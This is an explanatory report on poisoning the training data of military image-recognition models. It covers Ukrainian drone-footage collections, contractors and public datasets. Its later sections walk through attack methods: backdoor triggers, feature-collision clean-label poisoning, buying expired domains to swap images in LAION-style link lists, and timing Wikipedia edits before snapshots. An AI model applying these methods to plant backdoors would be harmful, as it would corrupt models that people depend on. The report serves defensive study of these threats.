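# Poisoning of Military Image-Recognition Training Data through Crowdsourced, Open-Source and Commercial Imagery

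## How a military recognition model is trained, and what poisoning it means

Military image recognition is the use of computer programs to find and name vehicles, aircraft, drones or people in pictures. Armed forces want such programs because drones and satellites deliver far more imagery than analysts can look through. To build one, engineers collect example pictures and label each with the object's class name and usually a box around it. A training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its output matches the labels. The result is a recognition model. Because the model learns what a tank looks like from the examples rather than from written rules, anyone who can change the examples can change the model. Doing so on purpose is called data poisoning.

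Conventional computer security keeps strangers out with firewalls, passwords and encryption. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) notes that dataset builders "often invite the outside world in" by collecting data from anonymous and unverified sources on the web. Military developers now collect some of their data this way too.

### From photographs to a working detector

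For example, in *AutoDetect*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) trained detectors for civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks. Because few military datasets are public, the team gathered 1,456 images from public online sources and labeled 2,438 objects in them.

Each label marks an object's location with a rectangle and gives its class, such as tank. A detector has to learn both, so an attacker has more possible goals than against a program that only sorts whole pictures. Liezenga and colleagues list a wrong class, a box in the wrong place, too many detections, and no detection.

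About 1,500 images are too few to train a large model from scratch. The team therefore started with two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, that had already been trained on other images, then trained them on its own dataset, MilCivVeh, for 30 passes. This second stage is called fine-tuning. Public datasets for the first stage are large. For example, MS COCO, a Microsoft dataset of everyday objects, has 328,000 images. Fine-tuning sets can be much smaller. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) uses 360 training images for 15 military vehicle classes, or 24 per class, plus 150 for validation (choosing settings during development) and 432 for the final test.

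Testing uses images left out of training. On clean data, the two TNO detectors reached mean F1 scores of 94.2 and 94.9 percent, where F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real objects found. These scores somewhat overstate how well the detectors perform, because the vehicles in MilCivVeh are large in the frame and the set lacks variety, as the team acknowledges.

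Held-out images can also be less independent than they look. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) uses infrared video of military vehicles from 2006 in which successive frames are almost identical. If a developer splits such frames at random between the training and test sets, the test mostly measures memorization. It also fails to reveal bad labels, because mislabeled footage has the same wrong class in both sets and the detector is scored as correct for repeating the error.

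Training continues after delivery because the enemy changes what the camera sees. At a September 2024 roundtable, transcribed in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, complained that models are updated perhaps twice a year while the other side starts covering things in tarps or using different vehicles. She wanted users in the field to label new images themselves and submit them for retraining. She also described a plan to give five vendors' tools to five user groups and grade the tools mainly on usability. The moderator, Gregory Allen, cited a colleague's view that models for Ukraine need to change every week.

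Faster retraining is a sensible response to a changing battlefield, but each round adds new images that few people have checked, which gives attackers another chance to poison the training data. AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025), describes the same weakness in detectors that guard industrial control systems. These detectors often retrain on data from live operation, so an attacker who imitates faulty sensor readings during that period can teach them to ignore a later attack.

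### The definition in symbols

If an attacker controls *m* of a defender's *n* training images, the poison count is *m* and the poisoning rate is *r* = *m*/*n*. Adding new images increases *n*, but altering existing ones does not. To reach a rate of 30 percent in a set that starts with 360 images, an attacker must alter 108 of them or add about 155.

Training looks for the parameters θ that make the average error over all images as small as possible. With poison in the set, and with every image counting equally, that average splits in two:

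average error(θ) = (1 − *r*) × error on clean images(θ) + *r* × error on poisoned images(θ)

The poisoning rate *r* is thus the weight of the attacker's images in the training objective. When clean and poisoned images label the same kind of object differently, the model learns the clean label as long as *r* is small. But even a small *r* may be enough to determine how the model responds to something absent from the clean images, such as a strange marking. In much of the literature, the amount of poison needed depends on which of these situations the attacker can create.

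Goldblum and colleagues describe the attacker's task as a nested problem. Let *X*c be the clean images and *X*p the poisoned ones, which the attacker picks from a set of permissible images *C*. The defender unknowingly trains on both, producing a model with parameters θ′. The attacker wants to choose *X*p so that this model gives the attacker's chosen answer on a target image. This is difficult because the attacker must predict the outcome of someone else's training run to know whether a poisoned image will work.

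A poisoning rate means little unless the set it refers to is known. In the 360-image set, someone who changes the labels on 12 of the 24 pictures of one vehicle controls 3.3 percent of the images but half of the examples from which the model learns that vehicle during fine-tuning. The poison may also be in the pretraining data. Goldblum and colleagues describe such poison persisting after fine-tuning on clean images, and NIST mentions backdoors designed to survive a clean retraining of a network's last few layers. A developer with a clean military dataset can therefore still inherit a fault from the public pretraining data.

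### What the attacker may want

NIST sorts poisoning attacks by what they do to the finished model. Applied to the three-class detector, and leaving aside attacks that tamper with the model's parameters directly, its categories look like this:

| Aim | Effect on the detector | Result on a clean test | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| General degradation (NIST: availability poisoning) | Confuses cars, trucks and tanks everywhere | Scores usually drop visibly | Training data; plain label changes may take a large share of it |
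| Targeted error | Calls one particular tank a truck | Little or no change, unless the test includes that tank | Some training data |
| Backdoor | Calls any tank with the trigger, a chosen pattern or object, a truck | Little or no change, because no test image has the trigger | Some training data, and the scene at the moment of use |

The categories of poisoning are less distinct than they look in a table. NIST also describes subpopulation poisoning, which affects every example that shares certain features. A military equivalent would be an attack that makes a model fail on tanks under netting. That failure would be narrower than a general collapse but wider than failure on one vehicle, and testing would miss it if the test set contained no netting.

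Liezenga and colleagues tested their models twice, once on clean images and once on copies that all contained the trigger. A defender can run only the clean test, because they don't know what the trigger is.

Dirty-label poisoning uses false labels, such as "truck" on a picture of a tank, while clean-label poisoning alters the picture and leaves a label that still looks correct. NIST calls clean-label poisoning realistic wherever someone other than the attacker does the labeling. Its example is malware detection, where anyone can submit a file and antivirus tools label it. A stranger who posts vehicle photographs that a military contractor later labels is in much the same position.

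Correctly labeled pictures can also do damage. In one method, feature collision, the attacker slightly alters pictures of trucks so that a pretrained network's internal description of them is close to its description of one particular tank. Annotators correctly label the pictures as trucks. After fine-tuning, the model classifies anything with a similar internal description as a truck, including that tank. Goldblum and colleagues report a benchmark in which such methods were brittle when the attacker did not know the victim's network design and training settings, and NIST adds that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned images than dirty-label ones.

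Liezenga and colleagues doubt that invisible changes of this kind are a realistic way to attack a military, because strict cybersecurity protects its data and cameras. This argument is persuasive for imagery that never leaves military hands, but less so for a photograph from the open web, which its author could edit before any military system obtained a copy.

### Evasion, error and drift

Evasion fools a finished model during use, without altering its training data. Evasion and poisoning serve the same purpose, and military writers have treated them as alternatives. Strom (2021) compared their strength on simulated data in a US Marine Corps thesis, *Negative, suppression is VOID*. The two attacks may look identical on the battlefield. If a detector labels a tank with an odd pattern on its turret as a truck, the cause could be evasion or a backdoor planted during training, and telling them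 apart requires the model's training history.

Annotators can put false labels into the training set by mistake. This happens easily with military vehicles because several classes share a barrel, a turret, a hull and tracks, so an annotator can mistake a self-propelled howitzer for a tank. NIST leaves such errors out of its taxonomy because no one is attacking. A given set of wrong labels does the same harm whether the errors are accidental or deliberate, but an adversary may gain an advantage by choosing which labels are wrong.

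Drift occurs when the vehicles, the seasons or the enemy's habits change after the developer has collected correct images and labels. Moore's tarps are drift that an enemy caused on purpose, but the old training set remains a true record of what tanks looked like when it was collected.

### Four hard cases

An authentic photograph can be given a false label. Ukraine's armed forces released drone footage of what appeared to be Russian T-72s, but the military news site Sandboxx pointed to the puffy, rounded edges of their hulls and turrets, which are characteristic of inflatables. If an annotator missed this and labeled them "tank", the label would be false under rules that reserve "tank" for working vehicles. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) has separate classes for "metal tank" (2,994 images) and "plastic tank" (2,924 images), but a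 three-class scheme cannot record the distinction.

The makers of a decoy want to draw fire or attention now. Writers at West Point's Modern War Institute count weapons with automatic threat recognition among the reasons for having decoys, but fooling such a weapon is still deception at the moment of use. If the decoy also ends up mislabelled in somebody's dataset, that is an honest error caused by an enemy's ruse. It would be poisoning if the decoy had been placed so that its picture would enter a training set. Such an attack needs no computer access. Liezenga and colleagues suggest that an adversary could fix physical patches to vehicles or buildings that it expects the defender to record. In their own experiment, however, the imagined attacker also changed the labels, which can't be done by placing objects in the field.

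The use of tyres is better documented than most cases. Satellite pictures from August 2023 show a Russian Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2 air base with car tyres on its wings and fuselage. Moore told the CSIS roundtable that with tyres on top of the wings "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She did not mention Russia in that remark, but The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* took it as confirmation of Russia's motive, and The Defense Post's *Russia Covering Warplanes With Tires to Confuse Ukraine Missiles* (2024) also read it as referring to the Russian bombers. Others had suggested that the tyres give some physical protection against drones. The evidence that tyres confuse models is therefore one official's general statement, and Russia's purpose is a plausible inference.

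Laying the tyres changed the scene in front of finished systems, which is not poisoning. Some of those systems may be missile seekers that compare the view with a stored image library. The aircraft silhouettes on Russian airfields are not poisoning either, for the same reason. Justin Bronk of the British defence institute RUSI, in remarks that appear under RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields*, thought they were likely to be false targets for attack drones with simple image recognition. Poisoning could enter when the defender retrains on correctly labeled pictures of tyre-covered bombers. An opponent who expects this might start laying tyres on other things, hoping that the model has come to associate tyres with bombers. That is conjecture. Moore had a simpler worry, that the opponent would switch to another covering and break the model again.

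Propaganda contains many falsehoods. Forces News' *The art of deception* describes a Russian video of a drone strike on a Ukrainian M270 rocket launcher that was actually an inflatable decoy. In 2022 Moscow announced the destruction of HIMARS launchers almost daily while its forces were hunting wooden copies, according to Washington Post reporting retold in Euromaidan Press' *Masters of illusion* (2024). If a program later collects such a clip and labels it from the caption, a false example enters the training set and may well hurt the model. But the publisher aimed the clip at people, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines poisoning as deliberate injection intended to manipulate the model, so an accidental scrape would not count. NIST's looser definition requires only that an adversary control part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples,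 and one could argue either way about whether the clip meets it.

In the last case, a supplier sends only genuine, correctly labeled photographs, but picks them so that every tank stands in an open field and every truck on a road, or sends hundreds of trucks and a handful of tanks. A detector trained on these images may come to rely on the field rather than the turret, or to favor "truck" in doubtful cases. This is poisoning if the supplier chose the mixture to steer the model, since a permissible set *C* that allows altered pictures also allows unaltered ones. If the supplier merely had more pictures of trucks, it is an ordinary unbalanced dataset. Checking images one by one would not reveal the problem in either case.

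Intent separates poisoning from error and accident, since all three can harm the model and false data is neither necessary nor sufficient for poisoning. From here on, data poisoning means that someone deliberately alters or adds training data, true or false, so that the model trained on it behaves as that person wants. A failed attempt still counts, and its effectiveness is measured separately. Wrong or misleading data that arrives without that aim is contamination.

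This definition makes poisoning hard for defenders to identify, because it depends on intent, which is rarely visible in an image. Someone who finds forty trucks labeled "tank" has found contamination, but needs evidence from outside the images, such as who supplied them and what else that person supplied, before calling it poisoning. Laboratory researchers don't have this problem because they plant the poison themselves.

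## The sources of military training imagery

The ways an attacker could poison a model's training data depend on where the images come from and who labels them. Most of the public information concerns Ukraine. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukrainian officials and companies have published figures about their drone footage, often while looking for foreign partners or customers. Nearly all of these figures come from whoever runs the collection. They are good evidence that a collection exists and is large, but weaker evidence of the quality of its labels.

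Armed forces also look at far more imagery than they use to train models. A photograph that helped an artillery crew find a target may never have entered a training set, so for each source it matters whether anyone has shown that developers train on its images.

### Drone video from the front

Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026) reports that more than 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air and collect many terabytes of footage a day. Some are consumer models such as the Chinese-made DJI Mavic, and many others are small first-person-view drones that Ukrainian firms build, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study that draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers.

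One archive of this video belongs to OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system. Hunder (2024), in *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*, reported that the system began in 2022 as a live display that let commanders watch video from all nearby drone crews on one screen. Its team later started storing the video because they saw its value as a record of the war. By December 2024 the system served more than 15,000 crews. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, said the archive held two million hours of video and grew by five or six terabytes a day.

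Dmitriev proposed that developers use the footage to teach models combat tactics, how to spot targets and how well weapons work. Hunder mentions no model trained on OCHI video, and Dmitriev gave no details about the foreign allies he said were interested.

*Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) gives the same total of two million hours, also converted to 228 years, for the online portal that the Ukrainian state opened to allies in March 2026. These are probably OCHI's numbers, applied to the wrong system. An archive that grows by terabytes every day would hardly have stayed at two million hours for eighteen months, and the defense ministry measures its own collection in labeled frames.

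The state's collection is called Avengers. Hunder reported that it gathered video from CCTV cameras as well as drones. In 2024 the defense ministry declined to tell Hunder anything about Avengers, although the ministry had said earlier that it spotted 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week.

The ministry has since become more open. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes Avengers Labs, a training platform with a dataset of 5 million annotated frames. Most of the data comes directly from DELTA, the combat system Ukrainian forces use to share battlefield information. The same development center built DELTA and Avengers Labs. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defense systems, infantry and aerial targets, including the Shahed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities.

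The ministry says it trained DELTA's automatic target detector on the Avengers Labs dataset, and that the detector processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. It does not explain how it counted the targets the detector missed, or how often the detector raises a false alarm. The same announcement describes two common uses for models trained on the dataset. In one, an operator picks a target and the drone steers itself during the last stage of the attack. In the other, the drone enters an assigned area and looks for a target on its own. Errors in the training data could therefore affect weapons as well as the displays analysts watch.

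Five million consecutive frames would make about 56 hours of video at 25 frames a second, a common rate. Most drone footage never becomes training data, because someone has to choose frames from it and label them. *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* (Reuters, March 2026) quotes defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov on millions of annotated images from "tens of thousands of combat flights". If the 5 million frames came from that many flights, each flight supplied 50 to 500 of them on average. Many of those would show the same vehicle a few seconds apart, so there are fewer distinct scenes than frames.

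A second state platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, has a narrower purpose. Brave1 is Ukraine's defense innovation cluster, and the American software company Palantir supplied the technology. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says in *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* that the platform holds structured visual and thermal datasets of aerial targets, built from material that service members collected. Its first task is to train interceptor drones to detect and hit Shaheds without a pilot. In *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*, Gosselin-Malo (2026) reported in January that only Ukrainian firms could access it, mainly because the data was so sensitive.

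More than 100 Ukrainian companies had access to the Brave1 Dataroom by mid-2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Its datasets cover several types of aerial target, recorded in different weather, at different times of day and with different sensors. The ministry does not say how many images they contain. It says the government wants computer vision and AI on every drone at the front as soon as possible, so the number of models trained on these datasets is likely to grow.

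### Opening the data to companies and allies

During 2026 Ukraine let more and more outsiders train on its footage. Fedorov invited allies to do so in March. In April Ukraine announced that German partners would get battlefield data from DELTA and other systems (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). By August the first Ukrainian companies had signed licensing agreements for Avengers Labs. On August 24 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an AI partnership in Kyiv that included access to the platform.

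The UK government's announcement, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, called Britain the first international partner to gain access to the platform. This is hard to reconcile with the German deal unless the two deals cover different things. In *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, Livingstone (2026) suggests that they do, because Ukraine had given allies training data before but had never let another country use the systems on which it trains its own models.

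The access rules mostly control what leaves the platform. In UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, the ministry's inspector general, Yurii Myronenko, explains that outside developers send in their training and validation code, the training runs on the ministry's side, and the developers cannot copy the footage. He adds that security follows NIST guidelines and that major firms audit it every year. Livingstone reports that Ukraine also anonymizes the data and delays its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting.

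The ministry also screens applicants. A company's owners and managers must have no ties to Russia, and the company must not own a business there, be under Ukrainian or international sanctions, or operate in occupied territory. These rules address theft and espionage but show little about how the ministry checks incoming footage and labels. As a side effect, a developer who never handles the footage has to trust the ministry's labels to a large extent.

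British use of the platform for image recognition was still mostly a plan in late September 2026. The British government says the data comes from thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors, but neither of the first two pilot projects is a model that recognizes vehicles in pictures. The first turns buried fiber-optic cables into sensors that guard military bases, and the second concerns low-power AI chips. A defense source told Janes (2026) on August 27 that Britain was considering the data "for decision support and target identification functions". A month later the British defense ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses, and was particularly interested in technology that keeps working when communications or satellite navigation degrade.

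The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* creates no legal obligations, but it commits both sides to start with pilots and to put safeguards on data. It lists synthetic data and AI assurance among the topics for joint research. It also allows the two countries to extend the partnership's outputs to trusted allies if both agree. If those outputs include trained models, a third country could use a model trained on Ukrainian frames without having had access to the frames.

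### Reports from citizens

Ukrainian civilians can report enemy forces through eVorog ("e-Enemy"), a chatbot from the Ministry of Digital Transformation. About three years into the full-scale war, Fedorov, who then headed the ministry, said that Ukrainians in occupied territory had sent more than 660,000 reports about Russian troops, air defense systems and other equipment (Ukrinform, *Ukrainians actively helping Army via enemy spotting chatbot*). That averages about 4,200 reports a week over three years. By then the flow had dropped to hundreds a week, which he described as much lower than in the first year but still systematic.

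Fedorov said that the service differs from other chats because people can submit reports through Diia, the state app that Ukrainians use for identity documents and public services. He said this is how officials know the information is good and does not come from "the Russians who are trying to impose hoaxes". He gave no figures for how many false reports the login had stopped or missed. He also described the reports as depersonalized, but did not explain what record of the sender remains. A login identifies an account but does not establish that the account holder's photograph is reliable.

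He described using the reports for intelligence, with citizens "helping the Army attack the enemy", and did not mention training. He also did not say how many of the 660,000 reports included a picture. A text message that a column is moving through a village has military value but can't be used to train an image detector. A photograph would still need a label, and probably a bounding box, before a developer could train on it.

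Citizen images could still, in principle, reach a training set. The defense ministry says that most of the Avengers Labs data comes from DELTA but does not say where the rest comes from, and Avengers was already taking in CCTV video in 2024. The ministry does not name citizen reports as a source, so it is conjecture that eVorog pictures are used for training. A false report that fooled the chatbot would have more obvious uses, such as sending a drone to the wrong place.

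### The open web

The case for public images in military models is stronger. They can enter during both pretraining and fine-tuning.

Public images dominate the first stage. PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard benchmark for object detection, has 9,963 images, all from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with 24,640 labeled objects. MS COCO has 2.5 million labeled objects. Liezenga and colleagues write that military developers are adopting such datasets and the models trained on them, because building recognition software without them is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. They work at a defense research institute and are well placed to know, but they don't name any fielded system that uses these datasets or models. They also assume that nobody checks every image in a large open dataset, because that would be infeasible in most cases.

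CSIS reports similar practices in Ukraine's defense industry. Firms adopt open-source computer vision software and existing models to save time and money, particularly on drones that the army expects to lose. They then use small datasets to train small models, which run on cheap chips and are quick to retrain. According to CSIS, these datasets come from the company's own battlefield operations and from open-source data on social media. CSIS also reports that the military selects relevant data from the ministry's larger collection and lets firms train on it in a protected environment.

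This is the closest thing to direct evidence that public pictures can reach models on real weapons, but it is a general statement. CSIS does not name any company in this connection, estimate what share of any dataset comes from social media, or say whether developers check who first posted a clip. If developers collect widely, they may be training on Russian video as well as Ukrainian, including the propaganda clips of strikes on decoys.

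Fifty pictures from social media make up 1 percent of a 5,000-image dataset but only 0.001 percent of the 5 million frames in Avengers Labs, so an outsider's images can be a much larger share of a small company's dataset than of the state's.

TNO's MilCivVeh dataset, for example, is built from public pictures. Liezenga and colleagues annotated the images themselves but don't report who took them.

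Most of the pictures were taken from the ground. The team points out that many military uses would need views from the air, and that a set built from public images is a limited substitute for operational data. Ordinary vehicle photographs are therefore less useful for training a drone, because a tank at a parade looks quite different from one seen from 200 meters above. Frontline clips on social media have the right viewpoint, so they are probably more useful to a drone developer.

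MilCivVeh is a laboratory dataset, and TNO does not claim that any armed force trained on it. Nothing in the paper suggests that the images were poisoned before the researchers poisoned them.

### Contractors and commercial imagery

In 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, gave Enabled Intelligence a contract worth up to $708 million over seven years, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). Under the contract, named Sequoia, the company labels data to train computer vision algorithms for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company, has labeled data and built models for the military since 2020.

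DefenseScoop calls this labeling work foundational to NGA's part of Maven, the Pentagon program that began in 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone video automatically, so at least some of the labels behind Maven come from a private firm. The $708 million is a ceiling on orders and does not show how many images the company has labeled. Sequoia is a single-award contract, so NGA cannot compare the company's labels with those of a second supplier under the same deal.

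Enabled Intelligence also sells finished datasets through EView, its library of labeled camera, infrared and radar images and foreign-language audio. In June 2026 the company added more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war in Ukraine. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, said the footage was real, not simulated, and labeled for aerial object detection, vehicle classification and ground activity. The company offers it to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries.

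Kant did not disclose where the footage came from and declined to name the agencies and defense customers that the company works with. Half a million hours equals a quarter of what OCHI had collected by the end of 2024, and it is on sale outside Ukraine while the Ukrainian ministry forbids companies to download Avengers frames. The company may have bought video from units or drone makers, received it from an official partner, or gathered clips that others had already published. DefenseScoop's account does not make clear which, or which side's drones recorded the video. Any of these origins could be legitimate, but each would worry a buyer for different reasons.

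The undisclosed origin matters more if the library has many users, but the evidence does not establish that it does. DefenseScoop does not report that NGA or Maven uses the Ukrainian footage. The company's contract with NGA and its sale of the footage are documented, but a link between them is an assumption.

Other suppliers are no easier to trace. DefenseScoop also reports that Palantir partnered with Enabled Intelligence to improve the accuracy of AI models through better data labeling, so the same labeling firm serves both a US intelligence agency and a major military software company. The German company Lancelot Systems, which works in Ukraine, told Euromaidan Press that it had trained its AI on "millions" of videos, but the article does not say who supplied them.

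The sources document the use of commercial satellite images in intelligence more clearly than in training. Gosselin-Malo reports that Ukraine uses Palantir's MetaConstellation software to gather and display enemy positions with data from commercial satellites, sensors and drones, but she does not say that anyone trains models on the images. Euromaidan Press writes that Western countries, especially the United States, use satellite images, terrain footage and mock-up targets to develop military AI, but it doesn't say which operators sell the satellite images. Developers who photograph their own mock-ups know exactly what the pictures show, but a model trained on them learns what mock-ups look like, not real targets.

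### Who draws the boxes

An AI developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", told Euromaidan Press that labeling and cleaning the data are the bottleneck. In his experience, this step and the training take the most time and money, and the quality of the labels matters far more than the quality of the model. Other developers told the outlet that battlefield data varies widely in quality and is scattered across units and databases.

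Published accounts nevertheless identify the people who recorded the footage more often than the people who labeled it:

| Collection | Who took the images | Who labeled them |
|---|---|---|
| OCHI | Crews of Ukrainian drones | The founder describes no labeling |
| Avengers Labs | Mostly drone crews, through DELTA | The ministry does not say |
| Brave1 Dataroom | Service members | The ministry does not say |
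| eVorog | Citizens | Fedorov describes no labeling |
| Small datasets of Ukrainian firms | The firms' own drones, or strangers on social media | CSIS does not say |
| MilCivVeh | Strangers on the open web | The TNO researchers |
| Ukrainian footage in EView | The company does not say | Apparently Enabled Intelligence |
| Imagery under Sequoia | DefenseScoop does not say | Enabled Intelligence |

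Even when the labeler is known, the labeling method is often unclear. Watching 500,000 hours of video once at normal speed would take 250 people a year at 2,000 hours each, and drawing boxes takes much longer than watching. Enabled Intelligence may have labeled only selected frames, or software may have carried each label from one frame to the next, with people checking some of the results. Both are normal practice, and in either case "pre-labeled" would not mean that a person had looked at every object.

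Avengers Labs may have a related problem. DELTA's detector was trained on the Avengers frames, and the ministry keeps adding new data, most of it from DELTA. Labeling teams commonly let an existing model propose boxes for a person to correct, and it would be natural for the ministry to use the detector this way. If it does, and the people correcting the boxes are rushed, some of the detector's mistakes would become labels in the next training set. The ministry has not described its labeling process, so this is conjecture.

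## What an adversary can reach in each source

Most laboratory studies of poisoning begin with a training set that the researchers have already altered, then study the consequences. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) notes this assumption of access and examines how an outsider could get bad examples into a dataset. For military imagery, the answer depends on the source, because the person who takes a photograph is rarely the one who labels it, and often neither decides whether a developer trains on it.

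### Four separate powers

An adversary's access to training data consists of up to four powers:

1. To alter the image, by changing the file or by changing the scene before someone photographs it.
2. To set the label, either directly or by misleading the person or program that attaches it.
3. To influence which images a developer selects, and when.
4. To know how the developer will use the images, for example which classes the model must recognize.

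An attacker's knowledge of the target model matters because a doctored picture of a truck is useless against a model that detects only drones. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, also separates what an attacker knows from what an attacker can change.

Control over images can sometimes substitute for control over labels. Suppose a dataset pairs a web address with the fixed caption "truck". An attacker who controls the address and knows the caption can put a picture of a tank there, creating a dirty-label example without changing the label.

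In the table below, "documented" means someone has used the power on imagery of that kind, for any purpose, or the owner has published the relevant information. "Demonstrated" means researchers have shown the power by experiment or calculation. "Conjectured" means the power follows from how the source works. A conjectured power may still be real, since an armed force that found a saboteur among its annotators would have good reason not to disclose it.

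| Source | Alter the image | Set the label | Influence selection and timing | Know the use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone video | Documented, through decoys and covers in front of the camera | Conjectured | Conjectured | Documented in outline, in the Ukrainian ministry's announcements |
| Citizen reports | Conjectured | Conjectured | Documented attempts to divert reports | Conjectured |
| Open web | Demonstrated, for pictures behind expired web addresses | Demonstrated, by choosing pictures with useful captions | Demonstrated, for Wikipedia snapshots | Documented for public datasets; conjectured for military ones |
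| Satellite scenes | Documented for the ground and for copies on the web; conjectured for a supplier's archive | Conjectured | Conjectured | Conjectured |
| Labeling contractors | Conjectured | Documented for unreliable crowd workers; conjectured for saboteurs | Conjectured | Documented in outline, in contract reporting |

An outsider can usually influence the picture more easily than the label, except in sources where one person supplies both, such as a captioned social media post or a citizen's photograph with a description.

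### Replacing the picture behind a link

Many public image datasets are too large, and legally too awkward, to distribute as files. LAION-5B, for example, is a list of five billion web addresses with a caption for each, and the pictures would fill several hundred terabytes. Anyone training on it downloads the pictures from the original websites, perhaps years after the curator compiled the list, and by then an address may lead to a different picture.

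Carlini and colleagues call the deliberate use of this gap split-view poisoning, because the curator and the later user see different things at the same address. The simplest method is to buy an expired domain name. When a website owner stops paying for a name, anyone can register it and answer requests for the old pictures with new ones. The buyer doesn't need to break into anything or know when a victim will download the dataset, since every later download fetches the replacement.

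The team measured how much of ten datasets an attacker could take over this way. It counted a domain as expired if lookups from two data centers failed in both May and August 2022, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. At July 2023 prices, less than $60 a year was enough to control at least 0.01 percent of each dataset. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 of its 408 million listed pictures. For $1,000, the share ranges from 0.02 to 0.79 percent in the paper's text and from 0.01 to 0.61 percent in its table, depending on the dataset.

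Older lists are generally more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new lists are exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1 percent of its images for less than $1,000.

An attacker gains little by targeting a list that nobody still downloads, so the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90 percent of that dataset's pictures listed at their domains, and if at least half its requests were for pictures from that dataset. They found more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but their servers returned only error messages, so they poisoned no one's data.

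The buyer of a domain can't change the captions, but can choose domains by the captions already in the list. The researchers tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 pictures with poisoned ones and training a model that matches images to text. The model gave the wrong answer they wanted on a chosen image 60 percent of the time. Their ten target classes each appeared in several captions of images an attacker could replace. An attacker interested in one type of armored vehicle would also depend on what the lapsed websites had hosted, and might find very little.

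The team also looked for signs that someone had already carried out this attack, meaning domains that had changed hands and whose pictures had changed since the dataset's release. Among the domains that hosted more than ten images in CC3M, an older dataset of 3.3 million captioned pictures, similarity checks found one, and its new owner was serving advertisements. The search found no such domain in LAION-400M. But about 183 million of that dataset's pictures had changed measurably by August 2022, nearly all presumably for innocent reasons, and the team examined only a few thousand domains closely. These results are reasonable evidence against a large, crude attack before that date, but the search would probably miss a small one.

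Hashes, short fingerprints of the original files that let a downloader reject a changed picture, have since removed some of this exposure. By the paper's 2024 revision, six datasets included them. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. Three datasets released in 2023 or later had no hashes.

If a military team downloads its pictures and then labels its own copies, an adversary can't swap the pictures between labeling and download. However, the pretrained model the team starts from may have learned from images downloaded from a list of links. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that commercial foundation models, which companies train on broad public and private data and then adapt for other uses, give adversaries more ways to attack the military systems that use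 them. They discuss exposure in general and don't identify a poisoned military model.

### Timing an edit before a snapshot

Other datasets come from a live website that a curator copies at intervals. An attacker who can edit the site only briefly may still succeed by editing just before the curator copies it. The copy keeps the bad version even though moderators will soon correct the page. Carlini and colleagues worked out this attack, called frontrunning poisoning, for Wikipedia.

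Wikipedia's operators copy the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. The process takes nearly a day, and parallel programs go through the articles in order of their identification numbers. Its speed hardly varies from one snapshot to the next, so the time at which a program will copy article *i* is approximately

*t*(*i*) ≈ start of this snapshot + (time at which article *i* was copied last time − start of last snapshot)

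If the programs reached an article five hours into the last snapshot, they will probably reach it about five hours into the next, and the start time is public. The team inferred the previous copying times by checking which edits in the public edit history had made it into the snapshot, and its predictions were usually right to within about half an hour.

An attacker has to make a bad edit shortly before the article is copied, so that no one corrects it first. The researchers estimated from 18 months of edit history that about 32 percent of corrections take more than an hour. They combined this with the error in their predictions of when each article would be copied, and calculated that an attacker could get bad edits into the copies of 6.5 percent of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2 percent, and the highest figure was 25.3 percent.

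They call the 6.5 percent conservative, but add that limits on editing speed and bans on offending IP addresses would probably keep a real attacker below it. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists "Wikipedia and LAION Attacks (2023)" among prominent real-world cases of data poisoning. However, the researchers only measured what an attacker could do, and they made no edits and poisoned no public data.

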